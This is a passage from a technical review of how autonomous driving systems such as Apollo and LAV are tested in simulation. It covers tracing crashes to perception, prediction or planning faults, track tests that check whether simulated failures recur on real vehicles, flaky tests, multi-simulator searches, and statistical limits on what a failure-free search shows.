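Apollo also detected pedestrians much less reliably than cars across the tests. In scenes with the combined camera and lidar, the median detection rate was about 30% of frames for pedestrians and 80% for cars. Eleven bad outcomes is a small number given such low rates, but most simulations lasted only five seconds, and the researchers extended only those that looked dangerous.

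### Tracing an accident to a module

Feng, Ye and colleagues automated part of the diagnosis in *ROCAS* (2024). Their tool takes an accident that another search has found and works in four steps:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Change the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens. The object that had to change is the trigger.
3. Compare the messages that the driving system's modules exchanged in the two runs, and find the module whose output diverged first.
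4. Restore the original surroundings, and change that module's settings as little as possible until the accident disappears again.

Step 3 matters because Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found no solution in 12 hours. Each main module has less than a fifth of those settings.

Feng and colleagues applied the tool to 144 collisions and sudden stops that five earlier search tools had found in Apollo and LAV, a research driving system. They sorted these accidents into 12 types. Adding up their results by module gives 89 accidents in planning, 41 in prediction and 14 in perception.

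The largest type of prediction failure, with 37 cases, occurred because Apollo treated any vehicle slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. In one example, Apollo drove into a car that was crossing at 0.98 m/s. Raising the other car's speed to 1.2 m/s prevented the collision, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s.

In another 36 accidents, Apollo switched between overtaking another vehicle and giving way to it, then chose to give way too late to stop. In a further 43, it overtook a left-turning vehicle too aggressively. These three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents.

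Only seven of the 14 cases counted under perception were perception errors, all of them in LAV. In five, LAV took a red truck for a red traffic light and stopped in a roundabout, and in two it obeyed the wrong traffic light. Feng and colleagues put the other seven cases down to missing features. In four of these, another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and in three, LAV had no possible route to its destination and wandered into a kerb or vegetation.

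The tool's remedy for those seven also shows the limits of diagnosing by settings. LAV brakes when a network scores the need to brake above 0.1. Raising this threshold to 0.2 stopped LAV from braking for the red truck, but it took a threshold of 0.9 to stop it from braking for the wrong traffic light. The network still misreads the scene in both cases, and a car that brakes only at such a high score might ignore a real red light. All the changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further tests, but those tests were slight variations on the original runs. Feng and colleagues say that the tool can help to tune settings, not fix them.

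Step 3 can also misidentify the faulty module. It selects the first module whose behavior differed between the two runs, which isn't necessarily the first that made a mistake. If perception placed a truck 2 m too far away in both runs, its output would hardly differ between them, and step 3 would select the planner instead.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a method closer to the TaxiNet substitution. The method reruns a failure in simulation with counterfactual changes to find which module caused it, and which of that module's messages. On a set of real bugs from open-source driving software, it identified the right module and message every time.

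### 520 failures with 15 causes

In *SafePlanner* (2026), Kim, Han and colleagues searched for faults in Apollo's planning module. They combined 30 changes of driving situation, such as going from following a lane to stopping at a sign, with different manoeuvres by one other vehicle. In 20,635 tests they recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, of which at most 113 were collisions. Hazardous behaviours also included getting stuck and failing to complete a trip.

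Grouping the 520 failures by what Apollo's internal messages and the simulator had recorded gave 156 distinct cases. Manual analysis then traced these to 15 causes. The most common, a failure to complete turns at intersections, produced 88 of the 520, and the rarest produced two.

Apollo got stuck at stop signs 48 times for the same reason. It stops by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the part of the planner that handles stop signs can remove the wall. If the car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the stop line, Apollo no longer recognised the situation as a stop sign, so the wall stayed in place permanently.

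Another 50 cases arose because Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no more than 3.8 m apart, which is the 3.5 m lane width on the map plus a 0.3 m buffer. In the example that Kim and colleagues describe, the centres were 3.88 m apart, so Apollo did not change lanes, and it gave the driver no warning. The fault may lie as much in the map as in the planner, since two adjoining lanes 3.5 m wide should have centres 3.5 m apart.

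Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, including these two, and the problems disappeared with no apparent side effects. The four had produced 186 of the 520 failures. A successful patch is strong evidence for a diagnosis, because it changes the suspected cause inside the software. They did not test the other 11 diagnoses this way.

Kim and colleagues describe a perception problem in only one of the 15 causes, which accounts for two cases. Apollo did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 m away. The car needed only about 6.5 m to stop at its full braking rate of 6 m/s², so the late detection was well within the error budget. The car hit the vehicle anyway, because the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented full braking. Kim and colleagues rightly count this as a planning failure, though it would appear in a tally of perception errors.

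### What developers repair

Bug fixes also show where these systems go wrong. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, analysed 1,331 fixes, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. In their breakdown by algorithm, planning and navigation account for about 38%, perception and sensing for 5%, and prediction for 2%.

These fixes are changes to code, including corrections to build errors and documentation, and most have nothing to do with a simulated crash. The method also favours faults in planning over faults in perception. Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file and contained words such as "bug" or "error", but developers usually repair a network that misses pedestrians by training it on more data, which may never appear as such a fix.

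| Study | What it counts | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | About 1,800 failed runs | All | No such module | No such module |
| SimsV | 11 simulations with bad outcomes | Involved in every type described | Not counted | Involved in some types |
| Feng and colleagues | 144 accidents | 14, including 7 from missing features | 41 | 89 |
| Kim and colleagues | 520 hazardous behaviours | Involved in 2 | Not counted | All |
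| Chen and colleagues | Code fixes, by algorithm | 5% | 2% | 38% |

The first two searches set out to test perception, Kim and colleagues set out to test planning, and each study found the component it targeted at fault. The split between perception and planning failures therefore depends heavily on which component each study targeted, and averaging the rows would not give the share of failures that perception causes in real driving.

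The planning failures also have limited relevance to a system with a verified controller, because none of these studies reports a safety proof for the planner it tested. A proof that covered the decision to overtake or give way could rule out the kind of indecision that caused 36 accidents in Apollo, but it could not rule out a perception error such as failing to detect a deer.

### Searches that bypass perception

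A search that skips the camera and lidar and gives the planner every object's true position can't find perception failures, because the perception system never runs.

Nobody seems to have counted how many searches run perception. Shaw and colleagues' review doesn't give a count, and neither do the other studies in the table. SimsV ran Apollo's perception, and so did Kim and colleagues, since unstable detection contributed to one of the causes they found. Feng and colleagues list which tool found each type of accident among the 144, but not whether that tool ran perception.

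In their results, excluding the seven accidents caused by missing features, perception caused none of the remaining 124 in Apollo but 7 of the remaining 13 in LAV. This difference hints that most of the Apollo searches bypassed perception, but it could also mean that LAV's perception is worse or that the searches gave the two systems different kinds of scenario.

Kim and colleagues ran the perception network in their search and varied the position, speed and manoeuvres of one vehicle travelling in the same direction as the tested car. They did not vary the light or the weather, so it is unsurprising that perception played a part in only two of the 520 failures. A low count of perception failures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether perception ran and whether the search varied anything that could confuse it.

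### Types of failure and the evidence for them

The best evidence that something caused a failure is that changing it alone makes the failure disappear. The table compares the main types of failure by this standard.

| Type of failure | Example | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and shadow | TaxiNet strays on clear afternoons and in the early morning | Strong for shadow, since switching it off removed the fluctuations; weaker for dim light, which rests on the time of day |
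| Obscured or misleading markings | TaxiNet leaves the runway at an intersection; in Chakraborty and Bansal's study, it follows a side marking | Good for the intersection, from the map and images; strong for the side marking, since covering it prevented the failure |
| Unfamiliar or misread object | Apollo hits a deer; LAV stops for a red truck | Strong, since replacing the deer or removing the truck prevented the failure |
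| Intermittent detection | Apollo detects a pedestrian in 45% of frames and crashes | Moderate, from a recording that the researchers interpreted by hand |
| Late detection | Apollo sees a pedestrian only at close range and ends up in the wrong lane | Moderate, from recordings; planning also contributed |
| Planner indecision | Apollo switches between overtaking and giving way | Strong, since changing one setting prevented the accident |
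| Software fault | Apollo stays at a stop sign for good | Strong, since a patch removed the problem |
| Simulator or test fault | LAV starts in a place with no route to its destination | Moderate, from manual inspection |

The evidence that intermittent and late detection caused failures is weaker than it could be. An engineer could rerun the pedestrian crash with the missing detections filled in. If the crash still happened, the planner would be at fault.

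The last row concerns spurious failures. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of LAV's collisions with kerbs arose because the test placed the car at a junction or on a road running the wrong way, where a real car would seldom start. To rule out another kind of spurious failure, SimsV recorded the sensor data as it left the simulator, as it reached Apollo and as it reached perception, and checked that all three recordings matched one another and the objects in the scene. This excludes failures caused by lost or delayed data, but not those caused by unrealistic images. Simulators also have bugs, and Chen and colleagues counted 42 fixes to the way simulations are displayed.

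### How many separate problems?

The number of failures in a study depends on how often the search returns to the same weakness. TaxiNet's roughly 1,800 failures came from a few causes. If Fremont and colleagues had sampled twice as many runs, they would have found about 3,600 failures, probably with the same causes. Similarly, the 4,373 scenario files that Ji and colleagues generated to test Autoware fall into only 1,519 types.

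Counting causes is more informative, but it involves judgement. Kim and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if they trace them to different faults, while Feng and colleagues group accidents by how the car behaved, the consequences and the driving situation. Feng and colleagues' method counts the red truck and the wrong traffic light as separate types, even though the tool traced both to the same braking limit. The 15 causes in one study therefore can't be compared with the 12 types in another, and neither number shows how many problems remain.

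A rare cause can also matter more than a common one. Only two of the 520 failures that Kim and colleagues found were collisions with a stopped vehicle, but these were more dangerous than most of the cases in which the car did not move.

### What the searches rarely vary

Unfamiliar objects appear in these results only where someone added them to the simulator, because moving a familiar object or changing its speed doesn't make it unfamiliar. SimsV could choose from 11 pedestrians, five vehicles, one deer and one turkey, and found that Apollo detected both animals unreliably. It could not have found a problem with a fallen ladder or a person in a wheelchair, because the simulator's library had neither.

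Most of the searches did not test degraded sensors. The six parameters in the TaxiNet search did not include a dirty or misaligned lens. The simulator that SimsV used could not supply Apollo with radar data, and the researchers warn that real rain disturbs lidar in ways that still need study. When Tian and colleagues included sensor faults as a parameter, a tilted lidar caused violations in nearly every scenario. The other searches probably found few such failures because their parameters did not cover them.

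Sensor faults are easier to add to a search than unfamiliar objects. An engineer can describe a tilt with one number and apply it to any existing scenario, but someone has to think of each unfamiliar object and model it before the search can put it in the road.

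## Do failures found in simulation happen on real vehicles?

Nearly all the failures described so far happened only in a simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality, or create false confidence by not reproducing real failures. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but they can discover it by repeating the test on a vehicle. False confidence is harder to discover because nobody has a reason to repeat a test that passed.

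There is little direct evidence of how often failures found in simulation happen on real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception scores and 96 compared driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often tests passed or a driver had to take over.

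### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Few studies have taken failures found by a search and repeated them with a full-size car. One is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), led by Fremont, who also led the TaxiNet study. The team scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with cameras and lidar and built a copy of it in a driving simulator. They then ran the Apollo driving platform in the simulator and at the real site.

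In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The search varied three parameters: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 s). The specification was G(dist > 2.5 m), where dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 m from the car's centre can be almost touching the bumper.

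VerifAI drew 1,294 tests at random from the scenario, and 2% violated the specification. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to repeat on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but lay close to failures in the parameter space (M1 to M3), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passing tests (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

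| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

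On the track, five of the eight runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8% respectively. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty about other failures, because the eight runs repeat only two tests, both from the same cluster of failures. The search also found failures at longer starting delays, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

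The simulator was still useful for choosing tests. If simulator and track results were unrelated, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the 23 runs were independent. On the track, eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that rate, if 2% of randomly chosen runs were unsafe on the track, as in the simulator, the team would see one unsafe run every two days on average.

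Simulated distance predicted real distance poorly. Among the tests that were safe in simulation, the only unsafe run on the real vehicle came from M3, which had the second-largest simulated distance. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because similar tests failed, and that classification predicted the unsafe run better than M3's robustness value did.

### Did the track failures have the same causes?

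Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data from the six unsafe runs to see what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned. They hypothesized that perception caused one of the failures, prediction caused one and planning caused four. In the planning failures, Apollo alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and overtaking. Feng and colleagues later found the same kind of indecision towards other vehicles in simulated accidents.

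The perception failure caused the only collision. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood in the road, and hit it.

That collision happened in the first run of F1. The second run was also unsafe, but because of planning. The same test can therefore fail for different reasons, so a simulated failure that recurs on the track does not confirm an engineer's diagnosis of the simulated run. The engineer would also have to compare what the network detected in simulation with what it detected on the track.

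### Why simulated and real runs diverge

Some of the differences at GoMentum came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically at a set distance or delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out when the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five more times with those timings.

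The Skorokhod distance between two of the car's paths measures their worst mismatch in position or time, with 1 m or 1 s counting as 1. The average distance between a track run and its simulations was 5.1 to 10.9. A second measure, which averages the mismatch over the whole path, was 0.9 to 1.4. So the simulated paths were close to the real ones on average but far off at some moments.

A proof about the simulated car applies to the real one only if the safety margin exceeds the worst mismatch between them. The braking car stops 5 m short of the obstacle, so even the smallest of these mismatches would use up its margin. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

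They list several possible causes. A simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, and computer-drawn images differ from photographs in small ways that could change what a network detects. The simulated physics may also be incomplete. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which changes the timing.

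Small differences like these can add up to a crash. Suppose the braking car's real computer takes 0.1 s longer than the simulated one, which adds 2 m at 20 m/s, and its brakes provide 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², which adds another 3.0 m. The car needs 38.4 m to stop but starts braking 38.3 m from the obstacle, so it touches the obstacle even though its perception is perfect. In a simulator that leaves out both effects, the car stops 5 m before the obstacle.

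Engineers at several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described similar problems, including materials and reflections that simulators reproduce poorly and objects that simplified scenes leave out. One pointed out that the network itself may change. Developers often compress a network to fit a vehicle's smaller computer, and the compressed version can behave differently from the one they tested.

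Engineers may need real data to notice that a simulator is wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated stunts, such as J-turns, with real ones. The comparison exposed a physically impossible combination of errors in the simulator's sideways acceleration and body roll, which neither set of data revealed alone. The real vehicle reached only 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation, so turning rates had to be adjusted for speed before they could be compared. Measurements of the path's shape could be compared directly.

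### One small car, tested four ways

The track study could not separate the effects of perception from those of physics. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so with a small indoor car that had a camera and a depth sensor. They ran the same tests in four ways:

- **Simulation:** both the car and its sensor data are simulated.
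- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real car moves around the room, but its software receives simulated sensor data for each position.
- **Mixed reality:** a real car uses its real sensors, and the software inserts virtual objects into the data.
- **Reality:** the car, its sensors and the obstacles are all real.

One driving system was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other was modular. It grouped points from the depth sensor into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it with a conventional controller. The grouping method is a standard algorithm, not a neural network, so this system's perception is not learned. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

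| System and test | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
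| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A search in this simulator would have reported one false failure and missed two real ones. With hard obstacles, the camera network failed every simulated run but none of the real ones. In the new room, it failed every real run but none of the simulated ones. The modular system never failed in simulation but failed half of its real runs with hard obstacles.

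Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular system's failures to perception by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles, as in the TaxiNet study. All eight real runs then succeeded, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

The simulator's physics was inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were much tighter. These errors probably mattered little in the full system because the controller kept measuring the car's position and correcting its course. The controller could not correct a wrong obstacle position because it had no other source for that information.

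Putting a real car in the loop did not help much either when its sensor data were simulated. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as real driving in every test, although some lane departures occurred at slightly different places. The samples are small, and an indoor car is much slower than a road vehicle and never drives in rain or low sun. Mixed reality also loses much of simulation's speed, because a real vehicle has to drive every test in real time.

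A larger system showed a similar sensitivity to perception. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained driving policies in the CARLA simulator, then gave them a noisier overhead view calculated from a single camera. The best policy completed only 8 of 30 simulated trips. According to the paper, the noisier view caused both the collisions and the many red-light violations. The policies ranked in the same order when tested on a full-size vehicle. A simulator may therefore show which of several systems is safest even when it can't predict how often each will fail.

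### The same test can pass once and fail the next time

Researchers call a test flaky if repeating it unchanged can give a different result. The GoMentum simulator was designed to be deterministic, but five identical simulations of one track run still differed by an average of 3.7 on the Skorokhod measure. The variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. If a detection arrives a few milliseconds later, the planner may act on older information, so the car moves slightly differently and the next image changes too.

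Measured rates of flakiness vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study by Amini and colleagues in which up to 74% of tests in some set-ups showed "hard" flakiness, meaning that they switched between passing and failing.

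A search makes the problem worse because it reports only the tests that failed. Suppose 1,000 tests each have a 5% chance of failing at random. The search reports about 50 failures, but when the engineer reruns those tests, only two or three fail again. A guided search may also spend many more tests on conditions close to a random failure.

Discarding every flaky test would be a mistake, however, because real vehicles also behave differently from run to run. On the track, the smallest distance in F1 ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 m, and two runs were unsafe while two were safe. Discarding tests that fail only half the time would have removed the one that hit the pedestrian dummy. Estimating how often each test fails is more useful, but it takes many runs. Even if a test fails five times out of five, its true failure rate could be as low as 48% (the lower end of the 95% interval).

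### Shortening a flaky test

A long test gives small random differences more time to build up before the failure. Valle and colleagues shorten failing tests with delta debugging, which removes parts of a test while the failure still occurs. The standard method runs each shortened version once, so a single lucky pass can mislead it. Their version allows for flakiness:

1. Run the original test 30 times and group the failures by type.
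2. Remove part of the test and run the shorter version once.
3. If the result resembles the original failure, keep the shorter version and try removing more.
4. Repeat the shortened test 30 times to confirm that it produces the same type of failure about as reliably as before. If it doesn't, return to an earlier version.

One of their examples was a simulated rover that a neural network steered using camera images. With 30 repetitions, their method cut the time needed to reach the failure by 60% to 84% on average, depending on the circuit. The shortened tests took three to seven hours each to produce and reproduced the original failure in 93% to 100% of runs. Using 10 repetitions was faster, but on one circuit the failure recurred in only 56% of runs.

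A shorter test is easier to diagnose and would also be easier to stage on a track. But reproducing a failure reliably in a simulator doesn't make it more likely to happen on a real vehicle, since a fault in the simulator can cause the same failure every time.

### Searching in several simulators at once

Engineers can check for simulator faults by repeating a failure in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows one network driving the same 70 m road in three simulators. The network leaves its lane in two of them but not in the third.

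The MultiSim method runs every test in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators and by similar amounts. The researchers then repeated a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for searching in two simulators separately and combining the results afterwards. For searches in a single simulator, 47% of the failures also occurred in both of the others.

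Results varied widely around the average. With the same pair of simulators, 99% of the failures found were valid for one steering network and 25% for another, so an engineer can't assume that a pair that worked for one system will work for the next. For one of the three networks, a search in a single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, so the main benefit of using the pair was having fewer invalid failures to sort through.

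Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators reveals a real defect in the driving system. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a vehicle. Two of the three simulators use the same graphics software, Unity, and all three showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather. If simulators share an unrealistic feature, their agreement is weak evidence of a real defect. Requiring agreement could also discard a real perception failure that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce.

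### Learning when a fast simulator is good enough

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses two simulators to save time. One is realistic but slow, while the other is 1.8 to 4 times as fast but simplifies the physics, the sensors or both. For the driving system Autoware Mini, the realistic simulator is CARLA, where the system detects obstacles with lidar. The fast simulator bypasses perception by giving the system the obstacles' true positions. The other system tested, FrenetiX, is a motion planner.

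SimFusion first runs a set of scenarios in both a fast simulator and a realistic one, then trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will give the same result. During the search, it uses the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence and the realistic one otherwise.

The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all the agreement was on scenarios that passed. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in one simulator, only 7% to 25% also failed in the other, depending on the system and the direction of comparison. Given how often failures occurred in each simulator, unrelated results would agree on about 78% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX. The overall agreement rate is therefore almost no evidence that the fast simulator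 can identify failures.

SimFusion still found more failures than the alternatives in the same search time. The table shows the average number of failures per search that also occurred in the realistic simulator. The third method, a surrogate, predicts how dangerous a scenario will be and skips the simulation when the prediction is clear enough.

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Realistic simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
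|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, vehicle cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone, averaged over the three scenarios. The search times exclude the runs needed to confirm failures in the realistic simulator, and collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours.

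Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, but their check suggests that the classifier explains only part of it. When they compared SimFusion with choosing the simulator for each scenario at random, SimFusion's advantage was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. The FrenetiX figure implies that random choice found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the realistic simulator alone. Much of the gain seems to come from using a faster simulator some of the time, which allows more tests to be run.

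The fast simulator also missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in it and reran them in the realistic simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario. An engineer can use SimFusion to collect failures quickly, but shouldn't treat a pass in the fast simulator as evidence of safety. SimFusion's "validated" failures have also been checked only in another simulator, and judging by the GoMentum results, some of them would probably not happen on a real car.

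### Could the searches have found the real failures?

More simulated tests will not reveal a real failure if the simulator leaves out its cause. The small car's modular system hit real obstacles because of errors in the sensor data or in their processing, but the simulated depth sensor gave the system nearly ideal data. Moving the simulated obstacles to thousands of other positions might have exposed weaknesses in the planner, but not the errors that occurred with the real sensor. The search would need a realistic model of the sensor's noise, or a perception error model fitted to real recordings, to find those errors.

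The camera network's failures in the new room involved a different missing parameter, the surroundings. Lambertenghi and colleagues had copied the floor and lane markings into the simulator, but its scenery never changed, so it probably lacked the visual differences that caused the network's errors in reality. A search could cover this kind of failure only if it varied the surroundings as well as the track and obstacles.

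At GoMentum, the search found the test that led to the collision, even though none of its three parameters controlled the pedestrian's appearance or the light. By varying the pedestrian's timing, it found situations in which the car had little room for error, and on the track a missed detection then caused a crash. But the search could not look for conditions that made Apollo more likely to miss the pedestrian, such as dark clothing or low sun.

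Tian and colleagues did vary conditions that impair perception, by adding sensor faults to their search, and most of the violations they tried to reproduce on a real vehicle recurred. Their rates can't be compared directly with the 62.5% from GoMentum because the team used cardboard boxes as obstacles.

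## What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an engineer simulates 4,000 approaches with the braking car and none ends in a collision. Failures may still be common on the road. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Whether the 4,000 runs support a claim about that probability depends on how the engineer chose them.

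### What random tests can establish

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 4,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00075, or about one failure in 1,300 runs.

A car that fails more often than this has less than a 5% chance of passing the test, but that doesn't mean a car that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If a developer tests 100 versions that are all slightly worse than the limit, about five will pass even though none of them meets it.

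ISO 21448 contains the same rule for driving distance, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate of harm, where α is the accepted chance that an inadequate system passes. Oboril and colleagues suggested a target of one failure per million hours. With α = 5%, demonstrating that rate would take three million hours of driving without a failure.

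The engineer also has to set the length of the test in advance. A test that permits one failure needs about 6,300 runs to give the same bound as 4,000 runs with no failures. If the engineer plans 4,000 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 6,300, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Guided searches and invented probabilities

The 3/n bound applies only if the engineer draws the tests independently from the conditions the car will meet, so it doesn't cover tests chosen by a guided search. Suppose a cross-entropy search makes 100 random draws from those conditions, then places 3,900 tests around the lowest robustness values, which all occur in the early morning. If the car fails only at noon, those 3,900 tests had almost no chance of finding the failure. The 100 random tests still support a bound, but a looser one of 3%. Importance sampling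 can correct for uneven sampling when some runs fail, but if none do, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) designed *Part-X* for searches that end without finding a failure. It divides the parameter space into regions and fits a statistical model to the robustness values in each. If even a pessimistic prediction for a region stays above zero, Part-X classifies it as safe. It keeps testing and splitting the uncertain regions, then estimates how much of the space contains failures.

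The estimate depends on how well the models predict untested points, and those predictions could easily be wrong if the network fails abruptly below a certain sun angle. The result is also a share of the parameter space, not a failure rate on the road.

Random tests have a similar problem if the engineer invented the scenario's probabilities. The Scenic program for the braking car makes every time from 6 am to 6 pm equally likely. Suppose the car always fails in conditions that make up 0.05% of the program's draws but 1% of a winter commute. A test of 4,000 draws has a 14% chance of missing those conditions, in which case the engineer would report an upper bound of 0.075% on the failure rate of a car that fails in 1% of its real approaches on that commute.

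Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) measure this mismatch in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. They sort conditions into categories, such as clear weather on a highway by day, and compare each category's share of the tests with its share of real driving. Their measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. They report it as an interval because the engineer estimates the real shares from limited data.

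With a distance of 0.05, the tests could under-represent some set of conditions by 5 percentage points. If the car fails in exactly those conditions, its real failure rate is 5 percentage points higher than its rate in the tests, so a bound of 0.075% from the tests doesn't hold for the real rate.

### How much of the scenario has the search covered?

An engineer who can't estimate a failure rate can still report which conditions the search tried. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes each stretch of driving by which features are present, such as oncoming traffic or a crossing pedestrian. Each combination of features is a class, so n independent features give 2ⁿ classes. With three features there are eight classes, and a set of drives that contains only one of them has a coverage of 12.5%. The method also lists the classes that never occurred,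 so the engineer knows which combinations to try next.

The number of classes grows too fast for this to work with many features. Twenty features give more than a million classes. Dividing each of the six parameters in the TaxiNet search into ten ranges would also give a million cells, and 4,000 runs could reach at most 0.4% of them. Larger cells are easier to fill, but each test then stands for a wider range of conditions. A test with the sun at 30 degrees would fill a cell that runs from 0 to 45 degrees, even if the network fails below 10. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

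Coverage measured on real drives can also hide perception errors. Schallau and colleagues compute their features from the kind of scene description a perception system normally produces. If the network missed a pedestrian, the drive would count as one without a pedestrian.

### Planting known faults

A more direct way to check a search is to plant faults and count how often the search finds them. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted seven faults in a simple simulated car, including one that halved the range at which it could see road markings. They compared random tests with tests chosen to fill 216 cells, each a different combination of three distances on the map. In the same computing time, the chosen tests filled about 80% of the cells and the random tests 36%, but both methods found all seven faults. In further experiments,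 coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault.

The faults were probably too easy to trigger. Hawkins and Alexander had planted 20 but used only seven easy ones, because about a third of runs included an accident even with no planted fault. They could therefore have attributed an accident to a planted fault when it had another cause. Rerunning each failure without the planted fault would reveal such cases.

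A planted fault is informative only if it is about as rare as the faults the engineer worries about. A search of 4,000 random tests has a 98% chance of finding a fault that affects one scene in 1,000, but a 33% chance if it affects one in 10,000 and a 4% chance if it affects one in 100,000.

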